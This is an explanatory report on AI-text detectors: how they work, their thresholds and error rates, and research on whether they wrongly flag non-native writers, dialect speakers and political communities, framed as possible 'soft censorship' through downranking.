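# Soft censorship through writing style: AI-text detectors, model style and the groups they could disfavour

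## What is soft censorship by writing style, and how does an AI-text detector work?

An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It usually has only the finished text, so it judges mostly by style, including word choice, punctuation, sentence structure and predictability. Some people who have never used a language model write in a similar style. Soft censorship by writing style means that their writing stays up, but fewer people see or believe it because someone acted on a detector's score. Often nobody tells them why.

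The harm needs a chain of four links:

1. Language models write in a recognisable style.
2. A detector learns that style from examples.
3. A platform such as LinkedIn or Substack, or an editor with too many submissions, acts on the detector's score.
4. People who write in a similar way lose readers or work.

There is strong evidence that models have a recognisable style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current general-purpose models a single text and asked which company's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other developers, the models were right at most 35% of the time, perhaps because some of those developers train on output from the first three companies' models, so their own models inherit its style.

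The evidence about what happens to writers after a detector flags their work is mostly individual stories. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of professional experience. A prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote every word, and she believes she lost the job because of the result. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. Outsiders can't settle which of them is right, and most writers in McGraw's position would not have received the email. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out commas she used to include.

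The chain can come about in three ways. Accidental bias means that a detector unintentionally flags one group more often because that group's habits of wording, grammar or punctuation (its group-linked style) happen to resemble a model's. Careless deployment means that an operator runs a detector on kinds of text it handles badly, or treats a score as proof. Deliberate manipulation means that someone changes a model's style, or tampers with a detector, to get chosen people's writing flagged. Each needs its own test. A count of false flags by group can establish bias but not motive, and a laboratory demonstration that a detector can be rigged is not evidence that anyone has rigged one.

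### Whether it is censorship at all

Downranking means showing a text to fewer people without removing it. People disagree about whether a private company that does this is censoring anyone.

The case against calling this censorship starts from the word's narrow sense, an act of the state backed by penalties. A platform can't fine or jail a writer, who remains free to publish elsewhere. Any feed with more posts than screen space must put some above others, and no writer has a right to the top. Many readers would also like to see less machine-written text, and a company that ranks it lower is serving them. On this view, ranking is a form of editing, which is a kind of speech. The US Supreme Court's majority opinion in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) similarly treated a platform's choices about what to display as expressive activity.

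Those who do use the word "censorship" look at the effect on the writer. If a few platforms hold most of the readers, being free to publish elsewhere helps a writer little. Secrecy makes the effect worse, because a writer whose post disappears knows about it and can appeal, while a writer whose post is downranked sees only a low view count, which could have many causes. Broad definitions of censorship also don't require the state to be involved. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, gives the common definition as the suppression of content that someone deems "objectionable, harmful, or politically sensitive".

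Even that definition fits style-based downranking awkwardly, because a style filter acts regardless of content. It fits better if a style is associated with a community or political camp, since filtering the style then reduces the reach of what that group says. Intent is also hard to establish. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship as deliberate, but drops that requirement in a footnote because outsiders often cannot assess intent. The same difficulty applies to the intent behind a ranking formula. It seems most useful to keep "soft censorship" for the effect, a loss of reach or credibility without a ban, and to argue separately about whether the operator did wrong.

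Soft censorship by writing style means that writers lose readers because of how they write, but the term "soft censorship" also has an established use in research on language models. Noels and colleagues use it for when a model leaves out or plays down important facts rather than refusing to answer, which deprives the reader of information. They asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and counted an omission when a model left out a point that most of the others had mentioned. An answer about Stalin that didn't mention any accusation of genocide would be an example.

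### How detectors work

The oldest approach still in wide use rests on prediction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Anyone can run a finished text through a model and read off the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number:

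PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th word given everything before it. Low perplexity means predictable text. For example, "Please find attached the report you requested" is more predictable than "Please find attached the heron you requested". If, for simplicity, a model gives "report" a probability of one quarter, "heron" one in 100,000 and every other word one half, the perplexities are about 2.2 and 9.4, so changing one word roughly quadruples the perplexity.

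Models tend to pick words that they rate as probable, so detectors of this kind treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies within a text. But anything that makes human prose predictable also lowers its perplexity, including stock phrases, a plain vocabulary and textbook grammar. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a model's training data is also unusually predictable to that model. That may be why a detector in late 2022 labelled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

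A passage on an unusual subject has high perplexity whoever wrote it, and detectors that compare two models try to correct for this. The best known, Binoculars, divides a text's perplexity under one model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the same text are under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so dividing them cancels much of its effect, and a low ratio counts as a sign of AI. Binoculars needs no labelled training examples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that it caught 73% of the AI texts in an English benchmark but only 15% in a non-English one.

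Other detectors, such as those sold by Pangram and Originality.ai, are trained classifiers. A company collects many human and AI texts, then adjusts a neural network until it can tell them apart. The network learns whichever features separate the two groups, without anyone writing rules about em dashes, for example. Callison-Burch's list of likely cues includes the word "delve", ideas in groups of three, and sentences that open with "notably" or "crucially". He adds that detectors weigh patterns over a whole piece, so a single dash should not be enough to get it flagged as AI-written.

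Pangram focuses much of its effort on human texts that its classifier mislabels as AI-written. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) explains for the company that its engineers search web-scale collections for these texts, generate an AI text to match each one, and train on both. They also penalise the classifier much more heavily for misjudging a human text than for missing an AI one. Emi describes the hard cases as people who happen to write much as a language model does, and these are the people whom soft censorship by style would harm. The method should help them, provided that their writing is in the collections Pangram searches.

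Training can also teach a detector to rely on features that have nothing to do with prose. An early Pangram model did very well on a test set of Wikipedia articles but poorly on articles that staff had picked by hand. It had learned to look for a formatting error that garbled the phonetic spellings of people's names in the human half of the data. A detector could likewise come to rely on a habit of one social group if that habit were more common in one half of its training data.

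The newest kind of detector is a general-purpose model prompted to judge who wrote a text. Until recently this barely worked. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, level with Pangram 4.1, and unlike Pangram it can give reasons. Some of the reasons models give are poor. In about a tenth of its explanations for human texts, Opus 5.5 argued from a date in the text that the writing must be older than language models.

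All of these methods try to detect "LLM-generated text", but researchers have never agreed on what that is, as *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) points out. For example, the term may or may not cover an essay that a person wrote and a model then proofread. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one set of human-written student essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% after a model had made minor corrections. Whether those count as false accusations depends on the rule that the writer was supposed to follow. Published error rates mostly leave such texts out.

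### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector's output is normally a score, and someone has to decide how high is too high. That cut-off is the threshold. In the notation of Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, with s for the score and τ for the threshold:

False positive rate = Pr( s ≥ τ | a human wrote the text )

False negative rate = Pr( s < τ | an AI wrote the text )

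Raising τ never increases the false positive rate and never reduces the false negative rate. Fewer false accusations therefore mean more missed AI text, unless the scores of human and AI texts don't overlap at all. Originality.ai's results in their study depended heavily on how the threshold was set. With thresholds tuned separately for each kind of text, it missed at most 4.5% of AI passages. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all texts, it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

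The person who acts on a detector's result may not know what threshold produced it. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Imas note that the vendors' programming interfaces do not disclose the thresholds the companies use. A threshold can also produce a different error rate on new material. Visokay and colleagues took a smaller, free detector released by Pangram and set it to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was AI-written. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them, and a result about bilingual pages does not show how the detector treats bilingual people's writing. Still, an operator who installed that detector and relied on the 1% figure would clearly be deploying it carelessly.

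A ranking system could also work without a threshold. If an engineer uses the raw score in the formula that orders a feed, a human text with a middling score loses some reach but is not counted in any false positive rate.

### How accurate detectors are now

In one of the more careful comparisons, Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novel excerpts, news, blogs, product reviews, résumés and restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers then scored all the texts with three commercial detectors and an older open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table shows each detector's results at its best threshold for each kind of text.

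| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged (lowest to highest, by kind of text) | AI passages missed (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.75% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 7% |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Open-source RoBERTa | 31% to 78% | 51% |

The gap between the commercial products and the free classifier matters most here because an operator on a small budget may well choose the free one. The commercial figures are somewhat flattering because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same passages they then scored, and half of the human sample comes from old novels, which are nothing like social media posts. Short texts were harder to classify, as in most tests. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% and GPTZero 3.3%.

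Jabarian and Imas's more lasting contribution is probably the "policy cap". An institution first decides what share of human-written texts it will tolerate being wrongly flagged as AI, say 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the false positive rate on a relevant sample falls below that cap, and compares how much AI text each detector still catches. The institution therefore makes the moral choice before the technical one, and can compare products whose scores mean different things. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their 1,992 passages are too few to test it, because a single false flag would exceed the cap.

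In newer and larger tests, too, the best detectors rarely flag ordinary human text. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 10,000 documents from C4, a collection of web text that predates ChatGPT, and it flagged none. At 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The test was also not fully independent, because Pangram gave the team research credits, the team trained its own detector on Pangram's labels, and one member co-wrote Pangram's technical report. Across 19 sets of benchmark texts in the same study, Pangram 4 flagged 0.3% of the texts labelled human, though some texts with that label in such benchmarks contain AI-written material.

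Visokay and colleagues, who all work at universities, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged 2. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, ran version 4.1 on 9,687 human texts, and it flagged none. Those texts were all in English because the researchers had excluded the others, which might have been machine-translated. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on sale in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When Epoch AI had models imitate the same writers, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, so someone who tries to deceive a detector can sometimes succeed.

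Pangram's own estimates are consistent with the outside checks. In March 2025, Emi put the false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that the company now gives a rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or roughly 1 in 24,000 documents. Around 1 in 10,000 is a fair baseline for the best products on long English prose in full sentences. Weaker detectors can have false positive rates hundreds or thousands of times higher.

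None of these averages gives the false positive rate for any one group of writers. Suppose 1% of people share a style that a detector flags 1% of the time, and it never flags anyone else. Its overall false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, but the rate for that group is a hundred times higher. A policy cap would not catch this, because it applies to the whole sample. The errors would also not fall at random within the group, because the detector will probably keep flagging people whose ordinary prose is near its threshold.

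Pangram's own false positive rates vary widely by type of text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of an earlier version, lists a rate of 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.49% for poetry, about 25 times as high. Poems are easy to find in a test set because of their form, but a web crawl doesn't label a writer's first language, dialect or politics. Measuring false positive rates for these groups requires texts sorted by who wrote them, such as the TOEFL exam essays by non-native speakers that Liang and colleagues ran through detectors in 2023.

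## Are non-native writers flagged more often?

Some detectors flag English by non-native writers more often than English by native speakers. The size of the gap depends heavily on the detector and the kind of text. The most quoted figure, a false positive rate of 61%, is for seven detectors from 2023. Later researchers have mostly found smaller gaps in English and no consistent gap in Czech. Some of their results don't fit the usual explanation that learners write more predictable prose.

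### The 2023 study

The 61% comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang and colleagues (2023). They tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. People wrote all of these essays, so every flag was a false positive. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Even the best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, and 18 of those essays were flagged by all seven.

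Liang and colleagues attributed the flags to low perplexity, an explanation that co-author James Zou also gave to Education Week (2023). A learner who knows only one English word for "big" will use it every time, and a language model will assign that word a high probability. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, according to Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), which includes the study as a chapter.

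The team then tested whether changing the essays' wording would change how often the detectors flagged them. When ChatGPT replaced the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays with words a native speaker might choose, the average flag rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, according to Education Today's *AI Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays to sound non-native, their perplexity fell and the detectors flagged more of them. The second result is weaker evidence, because flagging an essay that ChatGPT has rewritten isn't clearly a mistake.

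The detectors that misclassified plain human prose as AI-written also missed AI text in fancier language. When the team had ChatGPT rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language, detection rates fell from up to 100% to at most 13%.

The study has serious limits as a measure of bias against non-native writers in general. Its 91 non-native essays were all by students from one country. The two groups also differed in age, and the Chinese students were answering an exam question while the Americans were doing schoolwork. This difference in task could explain some of the gap. The rewording test partly addresses this problem because it kept the writer and the question the same. It shows that word choice strongly affected these detectors, but not whether the students' plain wording came from their level of English or from the exam.

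### Larger tests in English

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) reduced this mismatch by comparing US school students with one another. They ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays from grades 6 to 12. English-language learners wrote 10,664 of them. Twelve of the 16 detectors gave the learners' essays a higher average score than the other students' essays.

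Stowe and colleagues then used regression to predict each detector's errors from the student's learner status, gender, race and economic status, along with the essay's length and perplexity. Being a learner still made a false flag significantly more likely for ten detectors and less likely for two. It accounted for at least 5% of the regression's predictive power, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, in only four of those ten. Holding perplexity constant probably makes the bias look smaller, because if a detector flags learners for their predictable prose, the regression attributes that effect to perplexity rather than to being a learner.

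The four detectors with the strongest effects were mostly inaccurate. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so guessing would give 50%. The four detectors' results were 26%, 48%, 67% and 81%. Desklib, the most accurate detector, reached 99%. Its average scores for learners and other students differed by 0.001, compared with 0.180 for the detector with the largest gap. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to be less biased, but with so few detectors, the correlation (−0.49) could be due to chance.

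Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than everyone else, but only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because the data contained nearly eight times as many essays by non-White learners, and a gap of the same size is easier to confirm in a larger group. Some biases, however, favoured disadvantaged students. Several detectors were more likely to flag students from better-off families, and most flagged Black students less often than others.

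The study doesn't show how often a school or an editor would falsely accuse a learner. Stowe and colleagues set each threshold so that false positives and false negatives were about equally common, but most operators would accept missing more AI text to make fewer false accusations. They also didn't test any commercial detectors.

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, examined language proficiency in more detail. They used 5,138 short essays by 2,569 students, nearly all of them Asian learners of English, on banning smoking in restaurants and the importance of part-time jobs. For each essay, 12 language models each wrote a counterpart, imitating a student of the same gender, field of study and level of English. Li and Wan then ran all the texts through ten free detectors. The student's level of English affected the accuracy of all ten detectors, and field of study affected the accuracy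 of five. Gender had no significant effect on any detector, although the paper's abstract suggests that it affected some.

Li and Wan's results mostly measure how well detectors identify AI text that imitates a learner's writing, so they don't show that detectors falsely accuse learners. Accuracy was calculated on human and AI texts together, with 12 AI texts for every human one. If the false positive rate for one group rose by 25 percentage points, that group's accuracy would fall by less than two points. Binoculars, which compares two models' predictions, was more accurate for people learning English as a foreign language (94.8%) than for native speakers (89.8%), but the native group had only 73 people.

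Many researchers write their abstracts in a second language. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on 72 abstracts from before 2022, and on versions that ChatGPT and Gemini had written or polished. The most accurate tool was also the most biased. This seems to conflict with the tendency that Stowe and colleagues found, but three tools are too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With 36 abstracts in each group, one false flag changes a group's rate by almost three percentage points. Pratama also classed authors as native or non-native by the country of their institution, so a Korean researcher at an American university would count as a native speaker.

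The polished versions suggest another way detectors could disadvantage non-native writers. Pratama notes that language models offer these researchers a cheap alternative to professional editing, and many journals allow such use. If non-native authors use a model to correct their English more often than native authors do, a detector that flags corrected text will flag them more often, even if it treats uncorrected prose from both groups the same. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged more than half of a set of student essays after a model had made minor corrections, which suggests the effect could be large.

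### Changing the style but not the writer

All these studies compare different people, who may differ in more than their command of English. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) instead compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers, from 2018 to 2025, before and after a native speaker edited each one. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three authors. More than half were academic texts, and most of the others were application essays. The writer and the content stayed the same, so any change in a detector's score had to come from the editing.

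Editing reduced false flags with some detectors and increased them with others, which suggests that the detectors do not all simply penalise non-native style. On the 104,752 documents from before 2023, the trained classifier MAGE wrongly flagged 21.9% of the originals and 8.9% of the edited versions. The rate rose from 24.7% to 30.1% with Fast-DetectGPT, which works from word probabilities, and from 19.5% to 26.4% with LastDE+, a similar tool. The paper gives two somewhat different sets of rates for these years, but both show changes in the same directions. Heavier editing generally produced larger changes. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth.

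A plausible reason, which Park and colleagues suggest but do not test directly, is that correct grammar is more predictable than faulty grammar. Fixing a learner's mistakes would then make a detector that relies on word probabilities more likely to flag the text. A trained classifier may rely on other signs of AI text that editing happens to remove. Paying for an editor could therefore make a false flag more or less likely, depending on which detector is used, and the writer usually doesn't know that.

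The absolute rates in this study are much less informative than the changes after editing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a 0-to-1 scale and set the threshold at 0.5 for all of them. One method then flagged every document and Binoculars flagged about one in a thousand, which probably reflects the conversion at least as much as the writing. The change in the false positive rate also depends on the threshold, although Park and colleagues state that it doesn't. A detector that already flags every original can't flag more documents after editing. The study shows that style affects the scores when the writer stays the same, but it included no native writers and no AI texts, so it can't show that detectors flag non-native writers more often than native ones.

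### Czech, and the conditions of writing

If learners' prose were more predictable in every language, the same bias should appear outside English. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested this in Czech by comparing 450 essays by people who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 by native schoolchildren. It also compared 29 essays by advanced learners with 29 by native pupils aged 16 to 18.

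The learners' essays were less predictable than the native children's. Converted to perplexity, the averages were about 32 for the learners and 24 for the children. For Liang and colleagues' English essays, the same method gave about 12 for the TOEFL group and 20 for the Americans, so the original difference was real but didn't appear in Czech.

Al Ali and colleagues attribute the contrast to two opposing effects. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while mistakes make it less so, because language models assign low probability to misspelt words and wrong endings. Czech has many more word endings than English, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes. If this is right, perplexity-based detectors pose the greatest risk to learners who use few words and make few mistakes. The advanced learners of Czech did write more predictably than the less advanced ones, but their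 predictability didn't differ significantly from that of native pupils aged 16 to 18.

The team then tested three detectors: a simple word-frequency model and a neural classifier, both of which they trained themselves, and a commercial product, Plagramme. The table gives the share of human essays that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Advanced learners | Native pupils aged 16–18 |
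|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Neural classifier, corrected version | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 3.5% |

No detector consistently flagged learners more often. The two home-made detectors were too inaccurate to use. Plagramme's result is the most relevant to real use, but its samples had at most 100 essays per group, too few to rule out a gap of a few percentage points. The advanced groups were so small that Plagramme's 3.5% represents a single essay.

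A formatting difference made the neural classifier seem strongly biased against non-native speakers. It initially flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's, but the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that none of the other texts had. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for the schoolchildren rose to 57.6%, higher than the rate for the learners.

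The kind of text also mattered far more than the writer's first language. The word-frequency model wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, roughly nine times its rate for learners' essays. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of Russian texts, Kirichenko (2026) argues that a strict brief, house rules or a template narrows a writer's choices and can make human prose look machine-written.

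To test whether such conditions affect scores, Kirichenko had models from four families carry out 45 writing tasks under three kinds of instruction, from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical signs of AI text. A model wrote every text in this comparison, so only the instructions changed. Three of the four scoring methods gave lower scores in response to the change, while the fourth, a language model acting as a judge, gave higher ones. In another test, removing the marks that emphasise words, without changing the words themselves, was alone sufficient to change a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".

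Kirichenko did not study non-native writers, and the main comparison used only machine-written texts, so the study is indirect evidence about human exam essays. It still adds to the doubt about Liang and colleagues' comparison. A TOEFL essay answers a set question in a set time, and many candidates have practised a standard structure for it. To separate the effect of the exam from that of the language, a study would need to give native and non-native adults the same question under the same conditions.

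### How large is the gap now?

In the most direct update, Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on Liang and colleagues' original English essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement on the detectors tested in 2023, which wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays on average, but the gap between the two groups is still wide for a commercial product. With only 91 TOEFL essays, the true rate for similar writing could plausibly be between about 16% and 33%. The figure also depends on the researchers' decision to average Plagramme's scores for single sentences to get a verdict on each essay.

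Low perplexity doesn't seem to explain Plagramme's errors. Its scores for the English essays barely correlated with how predictable the essays were, so something else about the TOEFL essays caused the errors, and nobody has established what. A company could therefore stop using perplexity and still have a detector biased against learners.

Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, but not Turnitin's, which many universities have used. Turnitin tested its detector on a larger collection of longer texts and reported no bias against non-native writers, according to *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023). However, the company was evaluating its own product, and longer texts are easier to classify. *Contra generative AI detection* concluded at the time that there was too little evidence to assert a bias either way. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*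 (2026) calls Liang and colleagues' dataset small and cites research in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers.

Most of the independent research covers free detectors. Stowe and colleagues, Li and Wan, and Park and colleagues left out commercial products, as did *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a benchmark that covers many other groups. The two independent tests of commercial products on English, by Al Ali and colleagues and by Pratama, each used fewer than 100 texts by non-native writers.

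Overall error rates limit how biased the best detectors can be. These detectors wrongly flag around 1 in 10,000 long English texts. At that rate, a detector could flag 61% of non-native writing only if such writing made up less than 1 in 6,000 of the texts tested. If non-native writers produced a tenth of the texts, their false positive rate could be at most 1 in 1,000, which could still be many times the rate for native writers. The limit also applies only to the kinds of text tested, which included few short essays written for English exams.

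The evidence that non-native writers are still flagged more often is strongest for English essays by students and exam candidates, and for free or less accurate detectors. Evidence on academic English is limited but suggests a gap too. Researchers found no consistent gap in Czech, and a result in one language can't be assumed to hold in another.

People still use the old 61% figure to describe current detectors. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a post by Do for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, opens with it and doesn't mention that the tests date from 2023. The post later says, correctly, that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors. The 61% is an average over seven early products, whose rates ran from 48% to nearly 98%, on 91 exam essays from one country. It was never an estimate of the risk to non-native writers in general, and a newer product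 flagged fewer than half as many of the same essays. Quoting it as today's rate would greatly overstate the danger from the best detectors and could understate the danger from the worst. An editor who uses a poor free detector at its default threshold might wrongly flag nearly everyone, including native speakers.

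## Are dialects, minority communities or political camps flagged more often?

Some detectors flag one dialect, community or political camp much more often than another, but which group is flagged more often varies between detectors. One detector even flags one group more often on Reddit and the other more often on YouTube. Nearly all the evidence comes from free detectors, often run on texts that are too short for them. Researchers have also often had to infer a writer's group from where the text appeared.

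### Reddit and YouTube comments

The main evidence on politics comes from *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, by Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026). They ran detectors on comments from 2019, when language models could rarely produce a convincing comment, and counted every flag as a mistake. (OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so a few comments could be machine-written, but probably too few to matter.)

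The Reddit comments came from r/Democrats, r/Republican and r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a forum where people discuss screenshots of tweets, mostly by Black users. Each comment had more than 50 tokens (roughly 40 words). The team tested Binoculars and three other detectors on them. RADAR is a classifier trained against a model that paraphrased text to evade it. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and counts the changes, because models tend to change machine-written prose less. Ghostbuster feeds word probabilities from older, weaker models into a simple classifier. The table shows the share of 2019 comments that each detector flagged, with 95% margins of error.

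| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.46% ± 3.92 | 40.00% ± 4.18 | 72.92% ± 3.76 |
| RAIDAR | 17.90% ± 3.38 | 11.20% ± 2.90 | 8.66% ± 2.41 |
| Binoculars | 15.20% ± 3.04 | 14.60% ± 2.91 | 21.42% ± 3.83 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.34% ± 2.93 | 18.12% ± 3.29 | 12.50% ± 2.77 |

Margins this wide suggest samples of about 500 comments per forum, although the team had collected more than 16,000 from each.

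All four detectors made far too many mistakes to be used on comments. Dutta and colleagues set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag only 1% of human texts in standard test data, but on Reddit both flagged roughly 9% to 18%. Even after the team retrained RAIDAR on its mistakes, it flagged 9% to 15% of YouTube comments.

The paper's abstract states that detectors disfavour liberal political discourse. RADAR and RAIDAR fit that claim, since both flagged comments from the Democratic forum about one and a half times as often as those from the Republican one. Binoculars flagged the two forums at nearly the same rate. Ghostbuster flagged the Republican forum more often, by almost five percentage points, which is about the largest gap that chance alone could plausibly produce.

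The YouTube results are weaker still. Dutta and colleagues compared comments on Fox News videos with comments on videos from CNN and MSNBC, which they treated as liberal. RADAR, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster all flagged MSNBC comments slightly more often than Fox comments, but only Ghostbuster's gap (21.4% against 18.6%) exceeded the margins of error. Each detector flagged CNN comments about as often as Fox comments. Ghostbuster's gap was in the opposite direction on the other platform, where it flagged conservatives more often.

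In the audit's comments from 2024, RAIDAR's gap between the two political forums shrank from seven points to one, while Binoculars' gap grew to five. Some of those comments may be machine-written, so a flag may not be a mistake.

The results for r/BlackPeopleTwitter also conflict. Of the three forums, RADAR and Binoculars flagged it at the highest rate, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it at the lowest. Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors may marginalise Black users, though their ethics statement exempts Binoculars and Ghostbuster. Their table supports exempting Ghostbuster, but the second exemption should be for RAIDAR, because Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter clearly more often than the other two forums.

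In the audit's most consistent result, the detectors RADAR, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged YouTube comments about LGBTQ people more often than comments in general on all three channels. Ghostbuster's gap was the widest, at 8 to 11 percentage points (for example, 28.2% against 17.3% on CNN), while RADAR's gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers selected these comments by subject, so supporters, opponents and LGBTQ people themselves may all have written them. The result therefore doesn't show that detectors flag LGBTQ writers more often.

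The Reddit comparisons also don't separate the effect of topic from the effect of who is writing. People in a party's forum discuss elections and legislation, while people in r/BlackPeopleTwitter often react to jokes. Forums are poor proxies for groups too. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their liberal and conservative forums only have liberal and conservative majorities, and anyone can comment in r/BlackPeopleTwitter, in any dialect. Kirichenko objects that researchers doing this kind of work look for unfairness in who the writers are and tend to overlook the conditions in which they write, and that objection applies here.

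The team examined the errors and found no clear cause. The texts that detectors classified correctly often differed little from those they misclassified in length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. A detector flagged one human comment, a line in capitals about "MOP BOSS MODE", that hardly resembles typical model prose.

Dutta and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors. The best of these rarely flag long human-written texts, so they could give very different results, but even they make more mistakes on texts as short as these comments.

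### Dialect, slang and political news

BAID, the benchmark by Basu and colleagues, covers many more groups, and its school essays come with records of who wrote them. It contains 208,166 human texts in seven categories: demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. The texts include essays, blog posts, tweets, text messages and news articles from existing collections. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an AI version of each text, keeping its meaning and imitating the style of the writer's group. Basu and colleagues measured bias only on the human texts, because a model's imitation of a group isn't evidence about the group.

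They ran four free detectors at their default thresholds. Desklib and E5-small are trained classifiers, RADAR is the detector from the Reddit audit, and ZipPy measures how well a text compresses alongside known AI text. The table gives the share of human texts wrongly flagged in three of the categories. The table omits RADAR because the published results for dialects imply that RADAR missed more AI texts than the benchmark contains.

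| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 1% |
| African American Vernacular English | 80% | 29% | 2% |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 74% | 65% | 2% |
| Formal sentences | 59% | 45% | 3% |
| The same content in "GenZ" slang | 88% | 96% | 1% |
| Left-leaning news | 7% | 94% | 19% |
| Neutral news | 11% | 97% | 17% |
| Right-leaning news | 5% | 92% | 18% |

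The largest gaps are for dialect and slang. E5-small flagged Singlish more than 20 times as often as Standard American English, and GenZ slang about twice as often as formal sentences. Desklib had smaller gaps in the same direction. ZipPy showed almost no gap because it labelled nearly every short text as human, including nearly all the AI-generated ones.

On these short texts, a flag from Desklib or E5-small was hardly evidence of AI writing. Desklib flagged 80% of the human texts in African American Vernacular English but only 66% of the AI imitations. E5-small flagged 96% of the human slang and almost none of the AI slang. An operator who ran either detector on such posts would mostly penalise human writers. The gaps may not come from dialect alone, though, because the African American texts are tweets and the Singlish ones are text messages.

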